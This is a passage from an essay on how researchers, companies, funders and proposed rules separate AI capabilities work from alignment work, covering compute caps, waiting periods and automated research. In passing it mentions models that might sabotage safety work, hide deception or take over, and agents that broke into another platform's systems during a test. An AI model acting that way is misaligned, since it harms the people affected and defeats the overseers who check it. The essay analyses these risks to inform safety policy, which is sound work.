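Christiano guessed roughly that 10% more capabilities researchers would make progress 3% faster. By that guess, the extra 500 capabilities researchers, a 5% increase, would bring AI forward by about eight weeks over ten years. You can't tell from the ratio whether 500 new safety researchers are worth those eight weeks, though they may well be.

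Ngo objects in *Defining alignment research* that the result also depends on whether the count includes applications researchers. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 do applications research, and all 500 newcomers to capabilities work on frontier models.

| Who counts as a capabilities researcher | Capabilities and safety researchers before | After | Growth in capabilities researchers | Capabilities researchers per safety researcher |
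|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the 10,000 | 10,000 and 1,000 | 10,500 and 1,500 | 5% | Falls from 10 to 7 |
| Only people working on frontier models | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,500 and 1,500 | 50% | Stays at 1 |

On the narrower count, the program doesn't improve the ratio, and it increases the frontier workforce by half. The count of safety researchers is open to the same doubt. A participant in the thread argued that some people who go into alignment should be counted on the capabilities side because they develop methods that work only on current models.

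The commenter who made up the numbers thought the even split was very pessimistic, and cited a survey of MATS alumni in which 49% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Leaving out the independent researchers, that is about 3 people in capabilities for every 100 in safety. Someone from MATS later gave a higher figure, based on long-term career data, of one capabilities job for every eight safety jobs, or about 12 per 100.

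The same person guessed that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 wouldn't be crazy. This guess matters more than the ratio. If it is 100, the 500 new capabilities researchers in the example offset the work of 5 safety researchers. If it is 10, they offset the work of 50, and if the two kinds of researcher have equal and opposite effects, they offset the work of all 500.

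It also matters who is counted. A few founders may matter more than hundreds of ordinary researchers, but a headcount gives them equal weight. Another participant thought that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of recruiting people to worry about AI risk, the recruiting has probably done more harm than good. Others replied that the recruiting would then also deserve credit for the whole movement that takes the risk seriously.

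Expert 8 argued from a headcount that one person makes little difference. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by 1/6,000. But far fewer people work on teams training frontier models. If there are 600, one more increases that total by 1/600, which is ten times as much. Expert 9 thought that a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the field's progress, in which case even the smaller headcount would understate their effect.

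### Getting approved as alignment

People who use "alignment" to mean good and "capabilities" to mean bad can make a project acceptable by relabeling it from capabilities to alignment. In Ngo's history, alignment researchers joined WebGPT because a model that could look things up might be more honest. Describing the project as "training a model to search the web and answer questions" leaves its value for safety an open question. The project might still have been worth doing, but someone would have had to show that browsing made the model more honest and that this would matter for stronger systems.

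*What just happened* gives a current example, "automating alignment research", which Ngo says Anthropic has been pushing hard. More specifically, this means training AI systems to propose ideas about neural networks, write code and run experiments. The same skills would help them build stronger AI. According to Ngo, defenders point to scenarios in which being good at alignment research does not mean being good at capabilities research. He finds it easy to imagine that such a program would have invented reasoning models if it had begun a few years earlier.

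A serious argument for the work doesn't depend on its name. Marks describes a plan in which developers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. The plan works only if every generation is capable enough to help and none sabotages the safety work or takes over. The argument is that this help is worth the acceleration. It may be right, and people can examine whether a particular model helps more with safety research than with building its successor, but they skip that comparison when they just call the project alignment research.

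A loose definition of alignment makes it easy to relabel capabilities work as alignment work. *Alignment and capabilities* argues that more compute counts as improving alignment, and by that standard chip manufacturing could qualify for alignment funding.

The label can also help companies recruit. Marks tried to restate part of Ngo's worry by imagining a recruiter who tells a candidate for a capabilities job that working there would indirectly support safety research like Marks's own. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for jobs reducing catastrophic risks try out for other roles. Expert 9 advised looking at the team and the type of work as well as the organization, because some companies that talk a lot about safety have large teams devoted to speeding up AI.

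### Leaving questions alone

Marks thinks the label also does harm when people take it seriously. In Marks's view, many alignment researchers "tiptoe around" questions that seem to be only about capabilities. Marks sympathizes with their reasons but thinks avoiding these questions makes good science difficult, because studying alignment keeps raising questions about capabilities, and vice versa. Other researchers study these questions but keep their work secret, which Marks thinks also holds back science.

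Ngo replied that he didn't want such restrictions either. He welcomed work on double descent, a pattern in which a network gets worse as it grows and then gets better again. He considered this work much more relevant to capabilities than some other research he liked, but valued it because people were trying to explain something that confused them.

A rule against "capabilities research" covers both studying double descent and publishing a method that halves the cost of training a frontier model, but the case against publishing the method is much stronger. Studying double descent might also help developers train better models, but people need to know how networks change as they grow in order to predict what larger ones will do. Someone can also study double descent for years without publishing any such method.

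Marks doesn't name a question that researchers have avoided, so it is hard to tell how much harm the habit does, but there is some evidence that it exists. One forum poster had several interpretability ideas but worried that interpretability could only speed up AI or leave timelines unchanged. That worry leaves out whatever interpretability might do for safety in the time available. Someone replied that it might even make sense to work on capabilities privately, to understand the system one is trying to align and predict which developments will be dangerous.

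ACS, a research group in Prague, held back for a more specific reason. Jan Kulveit recalls that at a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed how language models had nothing like a whiteboard for their thoughts, and how the right software around a model would make it a better agent. These seemed like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and kept studying the theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit says that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and that ACS had trouble keeping people and getting funding.

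Here the members knew which methods they were holding back and what they feared developers would do with them. If the premises about acceleration are right, their reasoning holds, even though it hurt the group. Another commenter suggested publishing a coded fingerprint of such ideas so researchers could later prove they had thought of them. Someone who had considered doing this replied that proving you had a good version of an idea would take a lot of writing, and maybe experiments, for an idea you didn't intend to use.

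### What career advisers mean by it

The 11 experts disagreed about whether to take jobs that advance capabilities, but they weren't all discussing the same jobs.

| Respondent | What the answer is mainly about | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Jobs at AI companies | Probably good for people early in their careers; avoid fundraising and publicity unless you really back the company |
| Expert 3 | Anything that brings general AI closer | Avoid it, or at least keep it private |
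| Expert 5 | Publishing advances, releasing models and attracting investors or newcomers | Work for a company that keeps its research closed and doesn't push the frontier |
| Expert 6 | Removing likely obstacles to general AI, such as the cost of training large models | Avoid it without a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards |
| Expert 8 | Fields of machine learning that people associate with capabilities | Consider them if you have other good reasons |
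| Expert 11 | Jobs at large AI companies | Take one if you can significantly improve trust between the companies; if you find a way to bring general AI six months closer, it is probably better to keep it to yourself |

Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs. The first is detecting fraud for a bank that keeps its software private. Experts 5 and 6 would have little objection to this, even though the work makes AI better at something. The second is promoting a frontier company's impressive new results. Experts 1 and 5 would usually advise against this, even though it involves no research.

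The last job is a junior engineering role making a frontier company's training more efficient. Expert 1 would probably recommend it for the skills, while Expert 6 would advise against it even if the person would learn a lot, unless it clearly helped alignment or came with careful safeguards. They really disagree about how to weigh a person's career against speeding up AI, whereas their apparent disagreement over the bank job comes mostly from the wording. Expert 6 thought that whether people could call a project "capabilities" at a glance was a poor guide to whether it was good or bad.

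80,000 Hours' current guidance avoids some of this confusion because it sorts jobs by what people do in them. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) recommends considering work on technical safety, company safety policies, and protecting models from theft. It advises people to avoid work on scaling, better architectures and better hardware, and also sales, fundraising and human resources, unless they trust the company enough to want it to succeed. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work if a primary effect is faster progress toward transformative AI, but it allows exceptions.

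One distinction in the guidance now looks out of date. The guidance predates reasoning models and describes work done after pretraining as generally less likely to contribute directly to acceleration. Someone relying on it might therefore underestimate how much a job training reasoning models would advance the frontier. But because the guidance names the activity, readers can see what has changed and correct for it, which they couldn't do if it warned only about "capabilities".

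In advice from 2026, Marks thinks it very unlikely that speeding up one's preferred AI company is the best way to improve the world. Marks lists better options, including independent evaluators, government institutes and the companies' own safety teams. Marks also notes that a company can often move people who don't care much about safety onto alignment work that improves products. A safety researcher who takes on that work may therefore just free someone else to work on capabilities.

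80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, addressed to OpenAI employees, tells people at frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon" and encourages them to use it. Marks also expects employees to lose influence as AI systems take over more of the research, but thinks this makes influence a weak reason to join a company.

### Whom to shun

Looking back on the argument with Agrippa, Ngo asked how anyone could decide whom to shun without a clear line between two kinds of research, and how one kind could be extremely good and the other extremely bad if they are so similar.

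The first question is less of a problem for Agrippa's proposal, which was about non-safety jobs at OpenAI and its competitors, because one can usually find out where someone works and what their job is. One commenter on *What just happened* goes further and avoids becoming close to anyone who works at a leading AI company or has worked on capabilities at one. This rule is easy to apply, but it includes a safety researcher at Anthropic and leaves out a university researcher who publishes a cheaper way to train large models.

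The same research can have very different effects depending on how others use it, as with the model that finds errors in code. So someone who wants to shun people for the effects of their work has to know how others used it, which they can seldom learn from a job title.

TW123, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks people who argue about the two labels often want to know whether someone is a good person for doing the research. If so, a better definition might settle what kind of work a person does, but people would still disagree about how much to blame someone who did harmful work for good reasons.

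### The case for a blunt rule

A defender of the blunt term can accept all this and still prefer a simple rule. Some cases, such as training the world's most capable model, are clear even though others are borderline. A rule that people apply somewhat too widely may also do less harm than letting everyone argue for their own exception.

Ngo gives a reason to distrust those exceptions. He thinks people can easily rationalize a line of research by its marginal impact, because there are "many possible scenarios" for the future. Someone who wants a particular job can focus on the scenarios in which taking it helps. He compares such people to an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but promises to invest your money while prices rise and withdraw it before they fall. The investor may be right but is easily fooled, and the investment makes the bubble bigger.

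Kulveit thinks that when money or status makes a harmful option attractive, people's beliefs usually shift until it seems harmless or even helpful, and that intelligence just gives them cleverer justifications. Expert 4 described someone who joins an AI company to learn, makes friends there, and comes to think that people exaggerate the risk, without ever hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Someone who follows a flat rule doesn't have to rely on judgment that the job may distort. Expert 3 defended the rule of thumb against advancing capabilities on similar grounds, saying that few people can tell which alignment problems are urgent enough to justify an exception.

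But people can also argue about what the rule means. A researcher who had promised never to do capabilities research could have joined WebGPT without feeling they had broken that promise, because they accepted that it was alignment research. Expert 5's objections to publishing advances and releasing models are harder to evade, because anyone can check whether a company has done either.

A flat rule also excludes useful work. Expert 2 thought a complete solution to alignment would have to include amplification, which uses AI to help people supervise AI, and that it was worth pursuing despite its close ties to capabilities. If everyone who worries about acceleration avoids such work, people who worry less will do it.

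80,000 Hours is wary of arguments that excuse a harmful job because of the good it will make possible later, since people can use them to justify unethical actions, but it doesn't reject them all. Ngo wants people to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be false or announce that their reasons have changed, but he doesn't ask for a flat ban on capabilities research. For example, someone might publicly say that they are joining a company on the understanding that it will stay behind the frontier. If the company then released the most capable model in the world, that person would have to leave or give a new reason for staying.

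## How do laboratories, funders and proposed rules draw the line?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published statements about safety and capabilities in early 2023, but neither company promised in them to stay behind the frontier. Someone who joins a company on the understanding that it will do so should check what it has promised.

### What the companies said in 2023

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, saying that the two were correlated in many ways and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But it also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise. Knowing whether that ratio has risen requires measuring the two separately, so OpenAI still needed the distinction.

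A rising ratio of safety to capabilities progress also doesn't limit capabilities progress. Suppose a company produces 100 units of capabilities progress and 10 units of safety progress in one year, then 1,000 and 200 in the next. The ratio has doubled, but the company is advancing capabilities ten times as fast.

OpenAI expected that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments, and that the most advanced ones might someday agree to limit how fast they increase training compute. This did not reassure the blogger Scott Alexander. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared OpenAI to an oil company that doesn't regret drilling or plan to stop, but intends to get everything right at some indefinite point in the future.

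Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts the company's research into three categories:

- Capabilities: research aimed at making AI systems better at tasks in general, such as more efficient language models or better reinforcement learning algorithms.
- Alignment capabilities: new ways of training AI systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless, including RLHF and debate.
- Alignment science: research into whether systems are really aligned, how well the training methods work, and whether they will keep working on more capable systems. Mechanistic interpretability belongs here.

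Anthropic generally didn't publish the first kind because it didn't want to speed up capabilities progress. This made the boundary between the first two categories important, and Anthropic put RLHF in the second. Like Christiano, it argued that later safety methods depended on RLHF. It added that more honest models are better assistants for alignment researchers, and that developers may invest more in safety if it makes their models more valuable. These arguments suggest that RLHF helped safety, but they don't rule out that it also advanced capabilities. The word "helpful" in the second category covers much of what users liked about InstructGPT.

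Anthropic did capabilities research because it thought safety researchers needed frontier models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It started deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

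A policy like this suits a company that is behind its rivals or level with them. If a company in the lead keeps its methods secret, its rivals may take longer to catch up, but the company still uses those methods to build the world's most capable model.

### What they say now

Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race by September 2026. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a critical post, which claims that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. According to the post, Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

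Outsiders can't easily check what impression people got in private. Anthropic's published position allowed either course. The company warned against safety research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology, and also against being so cautious that safety researchers only work with models far behind the frontier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company with responsible practices pushes its competitors to adopt them, partly because good candidates choose employers on that basis. He thinks this works better when the company is in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race for the lead makes others race too. He doubts that leading is worth the extra acceleration, since Amodei concedes that a company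 can also set a good example from second place.

Both companies now talk about capabilities as something they might have to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls for slower capability gains so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", though he doesn't want to halt training. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it can't assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities. In another statement that month, OpenAI said it would promote international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if capabilities then advance more slowly.

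The details came later or are still missing. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised that concrete proposals for pacing would come "soon". On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people.

These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that it is a mistake to discuss safety and capabilities separately. A company can't slow one down to let the other catch up unless it can distinguish them, at least roughly. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, offers a clearer vocabulary in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He distinguishes safety progress, which makes it possible to develop new capabilities safely, from risk evaluation and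 capability restraint, which is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. OpenAI's 2023 ratio was about safety progress, while its 2026 statements are largely about restraint.

OpenAI has also shown some restraint. In the summer of 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it tested and strengthened its controls. It continued other research.

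### Keeping results private

MIRI went further than Anthropic, announcing in 2018 that most of its new research would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release it. It feared that research meant to clear up confusion about intelligence might also help people build AI. It also wanted its researchers to be able to follow an idea without first working out whether it was safe to share.

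Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, someone had to classify a project correctly to know whether to keep it private. MIRI made secrecy the default, which is safer when nobody can predict what an idea will lead to. But outsiders then can't check the research or build on it, and donors can't easily tell whether it is any good.

As the Prague group ACS found, people seldom get credit for this kind of restraint. When they do, it tends to be for decisions that outsiders can see. Ngo, who criticizes Anthropic for much else, credits it in *What just happened* for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. He can do so because Anthropic later said when it had trained Claude. A group that is still hiding a method can't offer similar evidence of its restraint.

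Secrecy can also be profitable, which is why some of Marks's colleagues at Anthropic would object to publishing research that makes models more valuable. An outsider who knows only that a company withheld research can't tell whether it wanted to slow the field or protect its lead.

Anthropic's approach to demonstrations may be a better clue to its concerns. A company worried only about competitors has good reason to show what its models can do, as long as it doesn't reveal how. Concern about speeding up the whole field is a reason to hold back impressive demonstrations as well as methods, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it tried to be thoughtful about such demonstrations.

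Companies can also publish the effects of a method without publishing the method. OpenAI did this in September 2026 when it released figures on how much its researchers use AI agents and how often the agents succeed. The public can learn something from these figures about how fast capabilities research is changing, and competitors probably get little technical help from them.

### What a funder excludes

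When the US National Science Foundation invited proposals for research on safe machine learning in 2023, it excluded those that would increase safety mainly as "a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics" unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

Suppose a hospital's image classifier sometimes misses tumors. The Foundation would presumably reject a proposal to train a larger classifier that makes fewer mistakes of every kind. It could accept a proposal to make the existing classifier warn doctors when an image is unlike the images it was trained on.

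One person who publicized the program took this to mean that research with large side effects on capabilities was out of scope. Another objected that the wording excludes only research that makes AI safer by making it less incompetent on standard measures. The wording might still allow research that improves a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it), or tools for understanding models that help developers more than they help safety researchers.

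The objection is right about the wording, since the Foundation's criterion concerns how a project would improve safety, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to measure what else it improves. But the Foundation's criterion has a practical advantage, because reviewers can apply it to a proposal before anyone runs an experiment. A funder that also wanted to catch side effects could require grantees to report general benchmark scores before and after.

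### Rules that restrict research

A funder that draws the line badly may waste some money. A government that does so may ban useful research or allow something dangerous.

In 2025 MIRI published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Inspectors could enforce that limit without knowing whether a team wanted to sell the model or study it, because the number of operations doesn't depend on the team's purpose. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so a fixed limit becomes less effective over time.

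The draft therefore also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The verification part includes work many people wouldn't call capabilities research. For example, a method for training one model on thousands of small, scattered computers might not improve the model, but inspectors could no longer find the training run by looking for a large data center.

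The draft allows exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and an international technical body would decide how to apply the restrictions. Those decisions would be hard because they would often depend on predicting whether research will lead toward superintelligence. For example, a mathematician studying why networks learn some patterns before others couldn't be certain whether the work would do so.

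Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit how much computing power a company spends on capabilities research, without banning any particular topic. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Under their proposal, each company would take three steps:

1. Log every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it and which model and data it used.
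2. Classify the jobs as capabilities or non-capabilities work, using both AI systems and people.
3. Publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify.

The company would then have to keep capabilities research below a certain share of its compute, such as 15%. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with any of these.

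They admit that they can't give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases. But they don't think the exact boundary matters much, as long as companies can't use compute from the unrestricted category to greatly advance capabilities. So they would rather restrict some safety research by mistake than leave much capabilities research unrestricted.

In one example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research. After the change, it uses 19% for capabilities research and 11% for other research, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. Safety researchers as a group would probably gain. But a safety team that needed to train a frontier model, or whose interpretability method also made models better, would have to compete for a much smaller pool of compute.

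Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want people to use the year to set up something more durable. They mention MIRI's agreement as one option.

Experience at OpenAI suggests that a cap on all capabilities research might work better than a restriction on one model. In August 2026 the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. In the following week, researchers used 59.2% less computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models but 17.2% more on other models, and the increase made up for about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that the total computing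 power used for this work fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI imposed the restriction for security, not to slow research, but the episode shows how quickly researchers find another use for idle chips. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, moving an experiment to another model wouldn't get around the limit, because both models would count toward it.

### Slowing the step to a stronger model

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

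This request is narrower than slowing all capabilities research. The signatories asked for tools that would make pacing possible, and they singled out AI development done by AI. On a literal reading, that category excludes a human team that invents a better architecture without AI help. Lifland and colleagues themselves use "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability, however they build them.

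Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means. He thinks opponents will therefore accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters will promise benefits it wouldn't bring. The term "capabilities research" has the same problem, but a law has to define it.

Amodei has proposed that the law draw a line somewhere between two ways of using AI to develop AI. He points out that AI companies have used it for years for tasks such as writing code that filters data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human involvement or understanding.

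He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time, nobody could use the model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The passages quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, show that the two versions classify research differently. The legal proposal is closer to a test of effects, since it concerns whether people use the new model "to enhance the capabilities" of later ones. Anthropic's own rule covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", which is a test of intention.

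Suppose on the third day after training, a team has the new model repair a program that grades Claude's answers for honesty. The repaired grader also turns out to make training on mathematics more effective. Anthropic's rule seems to allow this, because the team was aiming at honesty. Amodei's proposed law might not, and Larsen and Dean would count the compute as capabilities research.

Even so, a rule based on intention could help safety researchers. They could use the company's best model for two weeks while their capabilities colleagues were limited to the previous one. The benefit would depend on what they could do in that time with an unfamiliar model.

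It is easier to estimate how much a waiting period would slow AI, though the estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, predicts that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If developers kept to the 14-day wait throughout, he expects delays of about two and four weeks, respectively.

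In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence. They estimate that the 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37 days. They use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and Lifland also relies on that group's modeling, so the two sets of results are not independent.

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. As a made-up example, suppose research goes twice as fast with the new model as without AI, and 1.8 times as fast with the old one. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take 108 days without AI, instead of 120. They can make up the difference in six days with the new model, so the wait delays each generation by about six days.

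In a more generous calculation for the 14-day rule, Häggström assumed that six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic lost control, and that no progress would happen during any of the waits. The waits would then total 84 days, which he still considered hopelessly inadequate. Amodei had hoped that slowing down could gain a year or two. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the alignment of the available models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he considers today's models a "gold mine of insight".

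Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports. The company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Limiting the research behind a model can therefore matter more than postponing its training, even though it is less visible.

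The rules also differ in who applies them:

| Rule | What it restricts | How it identifies the work | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Publication | The aim of the research | The company |
| The National Science Foundation's exclusion | Funding | How the project would improve safety | The funder |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and some research | Amount of compute; effects on progress toward superintelligence or on verification | An international technical body |
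| Larsen and Dean's cap | Share of compute spent on capabilities | Any positive effect on capabilities | The company, with an independent auditor |
| Amodei's proposed law | Some uses of a much stronger new model for 60 to 90 days | Whether the use enhances later frontier models | A government agency could extend the wait |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Some uses of a new frontier model | The aim of the research | The company |

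Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the head of the company that is winning. This concern matters most for rules based on intention, because the people who know what the research was for also have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to assess its models and safety practices, which should make a false description of its research riskier.

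Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model that presents an unacceptable risk. This avoids having to classify research, but someone has to judge the risk instead. Lifland supports giving the government that power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of assessing such risks is immature. He would rather cap the amount of compute that companies use for research.

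### When AI systems do the research

All these rules become harder to apply once AI systems do much of the research. A company can switch an AI system between interpretability and training frontier models by changing its instructions, whereas a person can spend a whole career on interpretability without learning how to train a frontier model.

A team that wants to make a model more honest and a team that wants to make it better at chemistry both have to write code, run training jobs on many chips, find out why a job crashed, and compare the results with an earlier model. An AI system that can do these things for the honesty team can do most of them for the chemistry team. OpenAI uses this overlap to argue for its own work, writing that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an automated safety or alignment researcher. The overlap also means that an automated safety researcher can do capabilities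 research.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. This measures running time, not output, so it doesn't mean that research went three or four times as fast.

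Between January and August, researchers gave agents more work in every phase of research. Researchers already used agents mainly for code, and increasingly used them for technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' work. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

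So agents are doing most of their work on tasks that alignment and capabilities research share. The two probably differ more in how researchers decide which questions matter and what would count as an answer, and people still mostly make those decisions themselves. OpenAI's figures don't show how far the skills the two require differ, because OpenAI sorted the tasks by phase and difficulty, not by whether they were for alignment or capabilities.

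If capabilities research and alignment research require different skills, AI systems may turn out to be better at capabilities research, because its results are often easier to check. A model that solves more mathematics problems has clearly improved at mathematics, while a model that shows fewer signs of deception may have become more honest or just better at hiding its deception. According to The Straits Times, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, but that doesn't show that alignment research sped up by the same amount.

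The same worry motivates the case for automating alignment research. If AI speeds up capabilities research anyway, human alignment researchers working alone will fall further behind. OpenAI expects AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, and thinks it won't make enough progress on alignment unless these systems work alongside its researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope such systems will discover new ways to keep AI aligned, while many safety experts fear that alignment won't keep up with other capabilities.

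Marks's version of the plan requires each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This is demanding because a single failure can make the whole plan fail. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten generations must succeed and each has an independent 95% chance of making the next one safe. All ten would succeed about 60% of the time. If each had a 99% chance, all ten would succeed about 90% of the time.

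The chances may not be independent. People might learn from each step and get better at the next one, but a model with a hidden flaw might pass it on to its successor, which would then help check the model after that.

Ngo doubts that the condition holds even now. In his account, RLHF was supposed to lead to better ways for people to check AI behavior, but Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems, which now rate answers, write evaluations and look for weaknesses in other models. His impression is that the company uses AI help too widely and haphazardly to reliably track whether even its current models are deceiving it. He gives no measurements, but the worry applies directly to a plan that relies on each model to check the next.

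Ngo also expects automated alignment research to speed up AI self-improvement much more than defenders of that research think, particularly if they train models to reason better about concepts, which almost anyone would call a general capability.

A company could reduce this risk by controlling what its AI researchers work on, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does. The company could also let them study existing models but not change how new ones are trained. But developers can use what the AI researchers learn about one model to train a better one, and will be under pressure to do so.

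Anthropic's proposed policy framework treats automated research and development as a danger to test for, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A regulator would have to find out whether a model can do AI research and how well its developer has limited the risk. The regulator wouldn't need to decide which of the model's projects count as capabilities research. But a model trained only to do alignment research might have to meet the same requirements as one trained to build its successor.
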